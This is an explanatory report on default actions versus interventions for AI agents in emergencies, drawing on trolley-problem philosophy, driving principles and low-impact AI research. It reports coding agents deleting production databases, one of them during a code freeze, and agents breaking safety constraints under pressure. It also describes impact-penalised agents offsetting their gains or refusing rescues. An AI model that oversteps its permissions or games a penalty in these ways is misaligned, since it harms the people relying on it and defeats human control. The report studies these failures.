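# Default actions and conservative choices for AI agents under time pressure

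## What an agent chooses between in an emergency

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents drive cars, and others run commands on a company's servers. Either kind can face an emergency, a situation in which serious harm is near and there is too little time to deliberate fully. The agent can then keep to the course it would otherwise follow, or depart from it to try to prevent the harm. But departing from it may hurt someone who was in no danger before.

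The rest of this report refers to two cases. In the first, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of an automated vehicle that cannot stop in time. The vehicle can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at whatever speed remains, or swerve towards someone else, such as a person on the pavement. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) reduces a large philosophical literature to roughly this form, in which a well-maintained car detects an imminent collision and will crash whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, though into different objects.

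NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue of five near a school and crossed quickly in front of a driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. The queue was in the opposite lane, so swerving left would have taken the Waymo towards other cars.

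In the second case, a software agent managing a company's database finds that a runaway job is writing 100 megabytes per second to a disk with 9 gigabytes left, so the disk will fill in 90 seconds. The agent can raise an alert and wait for an engineer, or delete files that it believes are unused.

The effect of a full disk depends on what the disk holds. According to *Disk Full Failure*, a page in the manual for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, a full data disk will not corrupt data, though it may block useful work. If the disk holds the write-ahead log, the running record of changes that the server uses to recover after a crash, the server may panic and shut down. The PostgreSQL wiki describes a crash followed by automatic recovery. In a runbook, the code-hosting company GitLab tells its engineers to focus on freeing space, after which the server should start up again.

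Deleting the wrong files is harder to undo. PostgreSQL used to keep its write-ahead log in a directory named "pg_xlog", and some users who were short of space mistook its contents for ordinary logs and deleted them. According to the PostgreSQL blog depesz, this is almost guaranteed to break the database and lose data. *Rename "pg_xlog" directory to "pg_wal"* (Haas, 2016) changed the name because the old one misled people. Some of these human users presumably made the mistake even with more than 90 seconds to decide.

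### Default course, intervention, spillover and time pressure

The default course is what the agent will do if it makes no new decision. For the vehicle, this is braking in its lane, if its designers programmed it to brake when something blocks the road. For the database agent, it is sending the alert and waiting. An intervention is a departure from the default course to prevent or reduce harm, such as the vehicle's swerve or the database agent's deletion.

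Spillover is harm or risk that an intervention imposes on people or systems the emergency did not threaten. The person on the pavement bears the spillover of the swerve. If the "unused" files belong to a billing system that shares the disk, the spillover of the deletion falls on that system and on the people waiting for their invoices.

A single deletion can do extensive damage. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with one call to the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), led to a 30-hour outage and disruption for the company's customers. The agent had misread a routine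 task and faced no emergency, so the incident is not evidence about choices made in haste.

Some interventions have no spillover. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), gives the example of an automated vehicle that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way. Similarly, a database agent might delete a temporary file that it created a minute earlier and that nothing else reads. The choice is hard when an intervention would help but would also spill over.

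An agent is under time pressure when the harm will occur before the agent or a person can make the checks they would otherwise make. Whether there is enough time depends on the check. Ninety seconds is long enough for a software agent to list which files other programs have open, but probably too short for an engineer to wake up, log in and reply. The vehicle may have only a second or two, which is too short for any person to reply.

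Davnall adds, following the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, that the car is under time pressure but its designers are not. The designers can decide what the car should do long before it leaves the factory, so they cannot use lack of time as an excuse, as a human driver can.

Earlier choices also affect how bad an emergency is. After the Santa Monica collision, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had been appropriately cautious before the child appeared, given how near it was to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The PostgreSQL manual similarly advises against waiting until the disk is completely full to act.

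### What a default course can be

An agent's default in an emergency can be an action. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and the bystander can choose to do nothing. Davnall points out that the vehicle case has no such option. The car can be expected to brake as hard as it can whichever way it goes, so the remaining choice is whether it also steers. Braking is itself an action, and a car that hits a pedestrian while braking has not merely allowed the collision to happen.

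Literally doing nothing may be worse than either option. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, discusses a self-driving car about to enter a curve. If the car takes the "do nothing" action, or no-op, it crashes.

A default chosen for safety can still cause harm. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a driverless car programmed to respond to a collision by either staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then classed the impact as a side collision and, instead of staying put, followed its default for that type of impact and started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

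Even a stationary car can do harm. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* reports that driverless cars have blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose cars do so for more than 30 minutes. A car that stops because it cannot interpret the scene ahead is following a cautious default, but if it stops in front of an ambulance, the delay can harm the patient.

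The definition of spillover above covers only interventions, so it excludes this kind of harm. That makes defaults look slightly better than they are, and a fair comparison has to count harm to outsiders from both defaults and interventions.

The default can also be easier or harder to reverse than the intervention. In the database case the default is usually easier to recover from, because a crashed server can restart but a file deleted without a backup is gone. Even so, orders that customers tried to place during the outage may be lost for good, and nobody can reverse an injury from a car that braked too late. Some interventions are also easy to undo. For example, when there is nothing to delete, the PostgreSQL manual suggests moving some of the database's files to another file system, and an administrator can later move them back. It is unclear whether an agent could move the files in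 90 seconds.

### Four reasons for preferring the default

People may want an agent to "do the conservative thing" in an emergency for any of four reasons. They often don't distinguish between these reasons, perhaps because all four support the same action in simple cases.

The moral reason is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If the vehicle swerves, it injures a person who would otherwise have been unharmed. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a similar position. It treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that Claude facilitates, and holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. For example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so on instruction. An agent that deletes files on its own initiative resembles the first adviser. The constitution's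 position only partly matches the moral reason, though, because facilitating a harm is not the same as letting one happen.

The epistemic reason is that agents are more likely to make mistakes when they judge in a hurry. This reason holds even for someone who sees no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. The agent may be wrong about which files are unused, and the mistake may grow. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step builds later steps on it. There is also some evidence that pressure itself makes agents more likely to break safety rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that shielding the planning part of an agent from signals of urgency and friction reduced its violations of safety constraints. It concludes that the violations were caused by the perception of pressure rather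 than the complexity of the task. This fault is different from misreading a directory name, since an agent can understand a rule and still come to treat it as negotiable.

But the epistemic reason for favouring defaults has limits. The Cruise vehicle followed a preset response and still went wrong, because it chose among its preset responses using a hurried classification.

The practical reason for taking the default action is that other people expect it. Davnall imagines schoolchildren running into the road. They may leap back towards the pavement or scatter, but braking in a straight line is at least what they can most easily predict the car will do. Similarly, an engineer who answers the disk alert will probably assume that the files are where they were yesterday. Anthropic, explaining why it relies on fixed rules for only some of Claude's conduct, acknowledges that such rules make a model's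 actions easier to predict and test but can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw.

The institutional reason is that the choice belongs to a human, however good the agent's judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", a standing order against changes to the production system. One can object to the deletion however well the agent weighed the risks, because a person had already made the decision. *Designing for Doubt* adds that agents usually proceed silently, leaving no record of what they did not know and no chance for anyone to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, assigns 60 of 695 cases to a category in which the user could see the failure but had no meaningful chance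 to stop it.

Developers have turned the institutional reason into rules. The one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate to a human if any of three conditions holds:

- its probability of success is below a set threshold;
- the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions;
- the cost exceeds the agent's own spending limit.

For the failing database, the second condition requires the agent to ask before deleting, at least if there is no backup. However, the rule doesn't account for the 90 seconds, so if nobody replies, the disk fills even though the agent followed the rule.

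Asking questions also has drawbacks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one human, where a question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that needs a person. In its specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", after considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends. Anthropic does not want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

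Changing the details of a case can affect some of the four reasons and not others. If an engineer has written an instruction in advance to delete everything in the exports folder when the disk is nearly full, the institutional reason for leaving that folder alone disappears, and the epistemic one weakens because the engineer had time to check. If the folder also holds another team's only copy of its work, the moral reason may remain. For the vehicle, perfect sensors and predictions would remove the epistemic reason but would not change the bystander's claim not to be hit. If every car in a city swerved left in such cases and everyone knew it, the practical reason would favour swerving left.

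### The positions and where they part

Many moral philosophers would apply the doing/allowing distinction to the agent's choice, since they hold that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent equal harm. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, would subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty grows in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from a baseline, which is the state or course of events used for comparison. A third group would have the agent act on its best estimate of the consequences, corrected for errors caused by haste. Courts that apply the sudden emergency doctrine ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same emergency. Engineers tend to choose beforehand a fallback response for when normal operation fails, such as bringing an automated vehicle to a minimal risk condition (usually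 a stop).

People who hold these positions can agree about a particular case for different reasons, so it helps to know what would change their minds. One factual question is whether staying on course or intervening does less harm in practice. The answer matters most to those who act on estimates and to engineers choosing a fallback, and less to someone who objects to swerving on moral grounds. Another question is how language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a database, behave under pressure. If they judge badly in a hurry or drop their constraints, the case for letting them intervene is weaker, even where intervention would be best in principle. The last question is how people judge an agent that did harm by staying on course compared with one that did harm by acting. Surveys and experiments can measure those judgements, but how much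 weight designers and courts should give them is a question of value.

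## Keeping course because causing harm is worse than allowing it

A driver is hurrying to save two people and can reach them in time only by driving past a third, Charlie, who will die without help. In a second case, Charlie will survive if nobody interferes, but a boulder blocks the road, and the driver can get past in time only by pushing it onto him. Either way two people live and one dies, yet driving past Charlie seems permissible and crushing him does not. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) attributes the difference to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. An AI agent that followed this distinction would need a stronger reason to harm others than to let an emergency take its course.

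### Where the distinction comes from

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. The judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime, and can satisfy them by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought the driver should obviously steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

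Her explanation distinguishes negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict, and the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge can help five people only by injuring one. Negative duties are generally stricter, so saving more people does not by itself justify the injury. Even a very strict positive duty, such as a parent's duty to feed their starving children, does not justify murder.

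Foot had once preferred another explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a harm that one foresees but does not intend. She gave it up because of cases like this one. A hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the sixth death would be a side effect. Foot's choice matters for AI agents because spillover is nearly always a side effect. A database agent that deletes the billing system's files does not intend to harm anyone, so a rule against intended harm would rarely restrain it.

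*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaces the driver with a bystander, who would only fail to save the five by doing nothing. Foot's duties therefore seem to forbid turning the trolley, since that would injure one person to help five. Yet Thomson thought the bystander may turn it, because doing so makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and throwing a switch does not itself infringe the one person's rights. Neither is true of a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

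Thomson's exception applies to the vehicle but not to the database. When the vehicle swerves, it redirects the existing threat to the pedestrian, which is the vehicle itself. Deleting files creates a new harm to stop an existing one. Sending the runaway job's output to another team's disk would be closer to turning the trolley. Someone who accepts the exception could therefore let a car swerve towards one person to save five and still tell the database agent to leave the files alone.

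Thomson, the leading advocate of the bystander's exception, later came to doubt it. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she no longer thinks she was right to reject Foot's solution, though it considers her new view mistaken.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) used rights to explain why negative duties would be stricter. He argued that a person's body and mind would not belong to that person if other people were allowed to damage them whenever the total benefit was large enough. Quinn also redrew the line between causing harm and allowing it. He called agency positive when a person's most direct contribution to a harm is an action, either their own or that of an object, and negative when it is a failure to act.

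Quinn's treatment of objects is useful for thinking about machines. In one of his cases, a train is carrying a rescuer to five people in danger, and the rescuer sees a man on the track. The rescuer could pull the cord to stop the train, but would then have to free the man and would reach the five too late to save them. Quinn classes letting the train run over the man as positive agency, even though it looks like inaction, because the rescuer controls the train and wants it to keep going.

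In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard builds on the idea of belonging. On her account, someone does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects their behaviour to the harm. A substantial fact is, roughly, something that happens rather than something that fails to happen. If Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls down a slope and crushes Victor, the chain is unbroken, so Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob does not park his car in its way, only the absence of his car links him to the death, so he merely allows the harm.

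Woollard thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters because doing harm imposes on the victim, while a duty to prevent harm imposes on the agent. She compares a person's body to a laptop. A laptop isn't really mine if other people may use it whenever they want, or if I must type out strangers' work on it whenever they would gain more than I would lose. For their bodies to be their own, people therefore need a constraint against others harming them and a permission to let some harms happen. She allows exceptions to both, and holds that people must sometimes make substantial sacrifices in an emergency.

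### Rachels, Kagan and the replies

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels challenged the distinction between causing harm and allowing it with two cases. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die, Rachels concluded that this difference has no moral importance in itself.

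Foot had already accepted that allowing a death can be as bad as causing one, since a parent can murder a child by starvation as well as by poison. Her view only requires the difference to matter in some cases. Richard Trammell replied to Rachels that extreme wickedness can hide a smaller moral difference, just as two wines may taste alike after someone adds the same bitter juice to both. Another problem is that Rachels's pair of cases leaves out the conflict that makes emergencies hard for an agent, where helping one person endangers another. Jones could have saved the child without hurting anyone.

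Comparisons between causing and allowing harm are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping that distinction separate from whether the agent intended the harm, could easily have prevented it, or made it certain rather than probable. Someone who dislikes a swerve because it looks deliberate may be reacting to the apparent intention rather than to the fact that the swerve causes harm.

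In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan argued that a factor may matter in one setting and not in another, so a pair of cases cannot establish its importance in general. This undermines both Rachels's argument and any argument that rests on the boulder case alone. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argued that defenders of the distinction between causing and allowing harm must also explain what it consists in and why it deserves so much weight. A person killed by a tram loses just as much whether someone steered it into them or failed to stop it.

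Woollard tries to provide that explanation. She would say that the constraint is meant to protect people's authority over what is theirs, not to protect them from every loss. A right to protection from every falling boulder would give each person a claim on everyone else's body and belongings. This seems a reasonable answer to Kagan, but it makes the distinction depend on people having bodies and property to protect, which is a problem when the agent is a machine.

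### Thresholds, and what an agent would need to know

Few defenders want an absolute ban on causing harm. Foot said she was not arguing that one may never injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes two ways to relax the ban within deontology, the family of moral theories in which duties and permissions do not depend mainly on how good the results are. In moderate deontology, the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for helping, but not infinitely stronger, so it is wrong to kill one person to save one but may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. In threshold deontology, the prohibition holds until the harm at stake reaches some limit, after which whether an act is right depends on its consequences.

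Let *A* be the expected harm that an intervention would avert and *S* its expected spillover. The moderate view permits the intervention only if *A* > *kS*, where *k* is well above 1. The threshold view forbids harmful interventions when *A* is below a limit *T*, and above *T* permits them if *A* > *S*.

Some invented numbers for the database show what the weight *k* does. In a crash, customers would lose 100 hours of work, and deleting the files would certainly prevent it. If the files are in use, deleting them would make another team lose 200 hours. An agent that gives both harms equal weight should delete the files unless the chance that they are in use exceeds 50%. With *k* = 5, the cut-off falls to 10%. This lower cut-off is much harder to apply in 90 seconds, because the agent has to tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance instead of only judging whether the files are probably unused.

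A threshold agent must instead determine whether the stakes are high enough to lift the prohibition, which depends on whether the database serves an archive of old invoices or an ambulance dispatcher. If it overestimates the emergency, it may lift the prohibition just when its judgement is worst. Both kinds of agent must also determine which of their options count as doing harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned this related doctrine into conditions that software can check. The action must not be forbidden, the agent must not intend the bad effects or use them as a means, and the total utility of the effects up to a time horizon *H* must exceed a positive number γ. Designers would therefore have to give every relevant effect a value and choose both *H* and γ. With a horizon of one hour, the database agent would count the outage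 but miss the invoices that fail to go out at the end of the month.

Uncertainty makes this harder. D'Alessandro points out that if designers forbid every act with any chance of serious harm, the agent can do nothing, since almost every act carries some risk. They could instead permit acts whose probability of being safe is above some cut-off. But when every option falls below the cut-off, the rule gives no reason to choose the least harmful one. The vehicle may well be in this position, because both braking and swerving could seriously hurt someone.

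*Absolutist AI* (2023) defends strict prohibitions despite such difficulties. It argues that people may not know what goals an advanced AI system has, so it is safer if the system would refuse to do some things for any goal. A system with bad goals could also misjudge when it had passed a threshold. This argument is strongest for acts that an agent will almost never have good reason to perform. It is weaker for acts like deleting a file or crossing a white line, which an agent sometimes has good reason to do.

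Developers have put versions of these views into guidance for language models. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces text in which Anthropic asks Claude to consider how probable, severe, reversible and widespread a harm is, and whether Claude would be its proximate cause. Being the direct cause is thus one of several considerations that Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent" that gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it. Under this constitution, distinctions such as enabling, redirecting and accelerating help determine when the constraints apply, so an agent would also have to draw those distinctions before the disk filled.

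### Does a machine that stays on course allow harm or do it?

The distinction favours the default course only if continuing counts as allowing harm. It does not for Foot's tram driver, who kills someone on either track. A braking car seems to be in the same position, as a University of Colorado teaching handout also suggests.

Foot's definition supports this. To allow a harm, in the sense that concerns her, an agent must refrain from stopping a sequence that is already under way. The sequence that threatens the pedestrian is the car's own movement. The car can do harm without making a new decision, because omissions can also be doings. Foot notes that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Woollard similarly thinks that a driver too frightened to steer away while skidding towards a pedestrian does harm, because we treat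 the car as an extension of the driver's body.

Woollard extends the point to automated vehicles by imagining a car that is taking a dying passenger to hospital when it meets a pedestrian stuck in a narrow road. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard thinks the car clearly must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that continuing would be doing harm. By that reasoning, a car that hits someone in its own lane also does harm, so its designers cannot defend braking in lane by saying that the car merely let the collision happen. If one person is in the lane and another is on the pavement, Foot's rule that the tram driver should do the least injury gives no preference for the lane as such.

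A vehicle can sometimes be a bystander, though. Woollard discusses a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car can brake and let the motorcycle hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that this is much less clear if the car is empty, because people are permitted to allow harm on the grounds that their bodies are their own, and that reason doesn't apply to an empty car. If everyone agreed that intervening was permissible, and the law protected the car's makers and owners, she thinks regulators could reasonably require it. If the car had passengers, intervening would put their bodies at risk, so they would need protection too.

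If Woollard is right, the constraint against doing harm still applies to machines, because the potential victims are people, but the permission to allow harm mostly does not. A machine that could help at no risk to anyone would therefore have no moral excuse for keeping to its default.

For the database agent, the answer depends on its relation to the runaway job:

- If the agent started the job and lets it run, it is like the tram driver, and the full disk is its own doing.
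- If someone else started the job and the agent is in charge of the server, it allows the harm, but it has a strict positive duty to help.
- If the agent merely has access to the server for some other task, it is a bystander with a weaker duty.

Being in charge does not entitle the agent to delete other people's files, since on Foot's view even a strict duty to help carries less weight than a duty not to injure. On Woollard's view, it also matters who owns the files. If they belong to another company that rents space on the server, deleting them imposes on that company. If one company owns everything, the better objection is that nobody authorised the agent to sacrifice some of that company's assets to save others.

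Because the car's response is programmed in advance, choosing a default is not an omission by the designer. A designer who writes "brake in lane" decides what will happen to the pedestrian just as much as one who writes "swerve". Woollard points out that designers have to program some response, so requiring them to make the car act demands no more of them than requiring them to make it refrain.

Whether keeping course counts as doing harm is less certain. Quinn's test would probably say it does, because designers control the car and want it to stay in its lane. But Woollard doubts the test. Someone who sees a log rolling towards an enemy, and hopes that it hits, can leave it alone without doing harm, while the frightened driver does harm without intending it. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) describes a more basic difficulty, which arises because our rules about permissible harm rely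 on rights and duties, and machines have neither. Woollard concludes that existing concepts may not settle the matter and that societies may need to agree on new conventions.

Even without an answer, designers cannot call either response passive. The two still differ because the person on the pavement was in no danger until the car swerved. Foot mentions in passing that it may matter whether a victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster. A group of engineers and lawyers has based a set of driving rules on that idea.

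### No transfer of danger to the uninvolved

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of a collaboration with Ford, starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others. Under its basic principle, the vehicle has a strict duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. The vehicle may break a traffic rule only if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and nobody else's safety suffers. Otherwise it follows explicit rules, and where a rule calls for judgement it may favour mobility if the risk is reasonable.

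To make this programmable, they define envelopes around the vehicle. The duty of care envelope is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user, and varies with things like speed and the road surface. The collision envelope is close to zero, with a margin for sensor error. When the software predicts that a pedestrian will enter the collision envelope, it works through the following options:

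1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps everyone outside the duty of care envelope.
2. If there is none, it may pass closer to the pedestrian than the envelope allows, but not to anyone else.
3. If that fails, it may break the traffic code, as long as nobody else enters the envelope and the vehicle can then return to lawful driving or reach a minimal risk condition.
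4. If no path avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still keeping clear of everyone else.

If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the double yellow line to avoid the pedestrian. If a car is in that lane, the vehicle stays in its own lane and brakes. The same reasoning rules out swerving towards a person on the pavement. In the Santa Monica collision, the principles would have required the Waymo to brake and not to swerve left into the queue.

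The rules are attractive because the vehicle only has to predict who will be near it, not how badly each person would be hurt. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that nobody can know how road users will react or what a particular impact will do, so it would be "practically impossible" to build a car that instantly calculates the best outcome. He also thinks people who follow the rules of the road should be able to expect that a car will not swerve into them to save someone else.

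However, the principles can forbid a small risk to one person that would save several. Suppose five pedestrians are in the road, and swerving would take the vehicle just inside a cyclist's safe distance, with a 2% chance of contact. The vehicle is not allowed to swerve, so it hits the five. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle can breach the duty of care envelope without a predicted collision, so the rule can forbid even a near miss. They also count any collision as harm regardless of severity, so a scrape between two cars weighs as much as a pedestrian's death. Since the vehicle will not intentionally create a second collision to resolve the first, an empty vehicle apparently could not steer into an empty parked van to spare a child.

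D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, and warn that too large an envelope can remove useful escape routes. A smaller envelope would permit more near misses, but would not help when the risk to the cyclist is real. Adding a threshold would help, for example by permitting a slight risk to one person when several would otherwise die, but the vehicle would then need the estimates that the principles were designed to avoid. Those who favour harm-minimising vehicles think such estimates are good enough to use.

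The philosophical support for the strict rule is also weaker than it looks. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's 1985 paper for the claim that rights come before utility, but in that paper Thomson allows even a bystander to turn the trolley towards one person, and Foot thinks the driver should. An automated vehicle resembles the driver, so both philosophers would probably let it swerve towards one person to save five.

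Gerdes also argues from responsibility, saying that the vehicle should resolve the conflict with "the person who created it" and leave others out. This works well for a driver who runs a red light, but less well for a nine-year-old who runs across the road near a school. It also fails when the vehicle is at fault. The principles treat a pedestrian as the "imminent hazard" even if the danger arose because the vehicle failed to keep its distance, and that pedestrian did no more to create the conflict than the person on the pavement.

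### Whether harm-averse principles make an agent safe

A rule can be morally right without being safe. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a delivery robot on a bridge that sees someone drowning. It might be morally permissible for the robot to risk pushing a person off the bridge on its way to the rescue, but few people would call that safe. D'Alessandro thinks safety should take priority over morality when they conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because safety measures are usually reversible and disasters often aren't.

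He also argues that harm-averse principles can be dangerous. One of his examples is the "paralysis argument" of the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost anything a person does slightly changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. Some of these children will go on to suffer or hurt others, and the person who acted will have helped cause that harm. Someone who does nothing merely allows whatever harms occur. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits do not make up the difference, then everyone should do as little as possible.

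An AI system that accepted this might simply stop working. D'Alessandro replies that people would replace such a system, and that a powerful one might act against them first to prevent its own future wrongdoing. He is concerned with human extinction rather than routine problems such as a full disk, and he grants that deontological rules may be useful for more limited systems. In a discussion of an earlier draft, he added that an agent's behaviour depends on both its rules and how it interprets the concepts in them. This applies to limited systems too, since a database agent that counts every remote effect of sending an alert as its own doing would have a reason not to send one.

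D'Alessandro believes that the philosopher Charlotte Unruh has the right answer to the paralysis argument. On her view, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand. This could matter to designers, who write their rules before anyone knows who will be in the road. If a policy of sometimes swerving lowered the risk for every person in a city, the constraint against doing harm would give no special reason to reject it. But the policy might raise the risk for a waiter who serves tables on the pavement all day and rarely crosses a road, and the constraint would still protect the waiter.

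## Penalising departures from a baseline: low-impact agents

A very capable AI system meant to filter spam could achieve this by shutting down the internet, and one meant to cure a person's cancer could destroy every cell in that person's body. Designers can forbid such actions one at a time, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that the list of prohibitions has to grow as the system becomes more powerful. They proposed giving the system a general reason to change little beyond its task. Designers would then not have to define harm, as they must if they program a constraint against causing it.

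### Low impact as part of the goal

Armstrong and Levinstein write the system's overall goal as

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is a penalty for its impact on the world, and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that success at the task can never pay for a very large impact.

*R* measures how much the world in which the system is running differs from one in which nobody ever turned it on. Any two such worlds differ physically in countless ways, so the comparison covers only a long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The facts need not concern human welfare. The hope is that a system could not gain much power without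 disturbing some of them.

They use probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which tips a very close election. They don't want to count the breakfast as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung the same election.

Penalising impact conflicts with rescues. If people ask a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, it will refuse, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which supplies one of the laser's two coordinates. Each evaluates its choice only by what would happen if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so supplying the right coordinate would change almost nothing. This works only if neither AI can observe that the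 other is running and people have planned the rescue beforehand, so it would not help a database agent faced with a runaway job that nobody expected.

Choosing the weight *μ* is also difficult. Designers could start with a value so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist, so a single step down could take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

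### Three baselines and a vase

Later work turned the idea into rules for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract an impact penalty from the reward at every step. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
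- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

To see how these differ, consider a vase on a conveyor belt that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and its designers want it to do that and then leave the vase alone.

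The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and in that case the vase breaks. An intact vase is therefore a departure from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

Neither of the other baselines causes the problem. The vase was intact at the start, so an intact vase is not a departure from the starting-state baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives one penalty, when it lifts the vase and earns the reward. After that, leaving the vase alone is the no-op and incurs no penalty.

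The starting-state baseline fails in a different case. Suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent's task is to walk to another square. The dish was full at the start, so eating the sushi would be an irreversible departure from the baseline. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt. This is interference, where the agent stops a change it did not cause. Both inaction baselines avoid it, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

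In an emergency, though, people want the agent to interfere. A server that is about to crash has departed from its healthy starting state, so the starting-state baseline gives the database agent a reason to prevent the crash, whoever started the runaway job. The inaction baseline includes the crash, because it would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that received a single reward for preventing the crash would then have a reason to let it happen, just as the other agent had a reason to break the vase. The sushi and the full disk differ in what people want to happen, and none of the three baselines contains that information.

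The stepwise baseline also needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which compare a simulation where the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one where it does nothing throughout.

### Measuring the change

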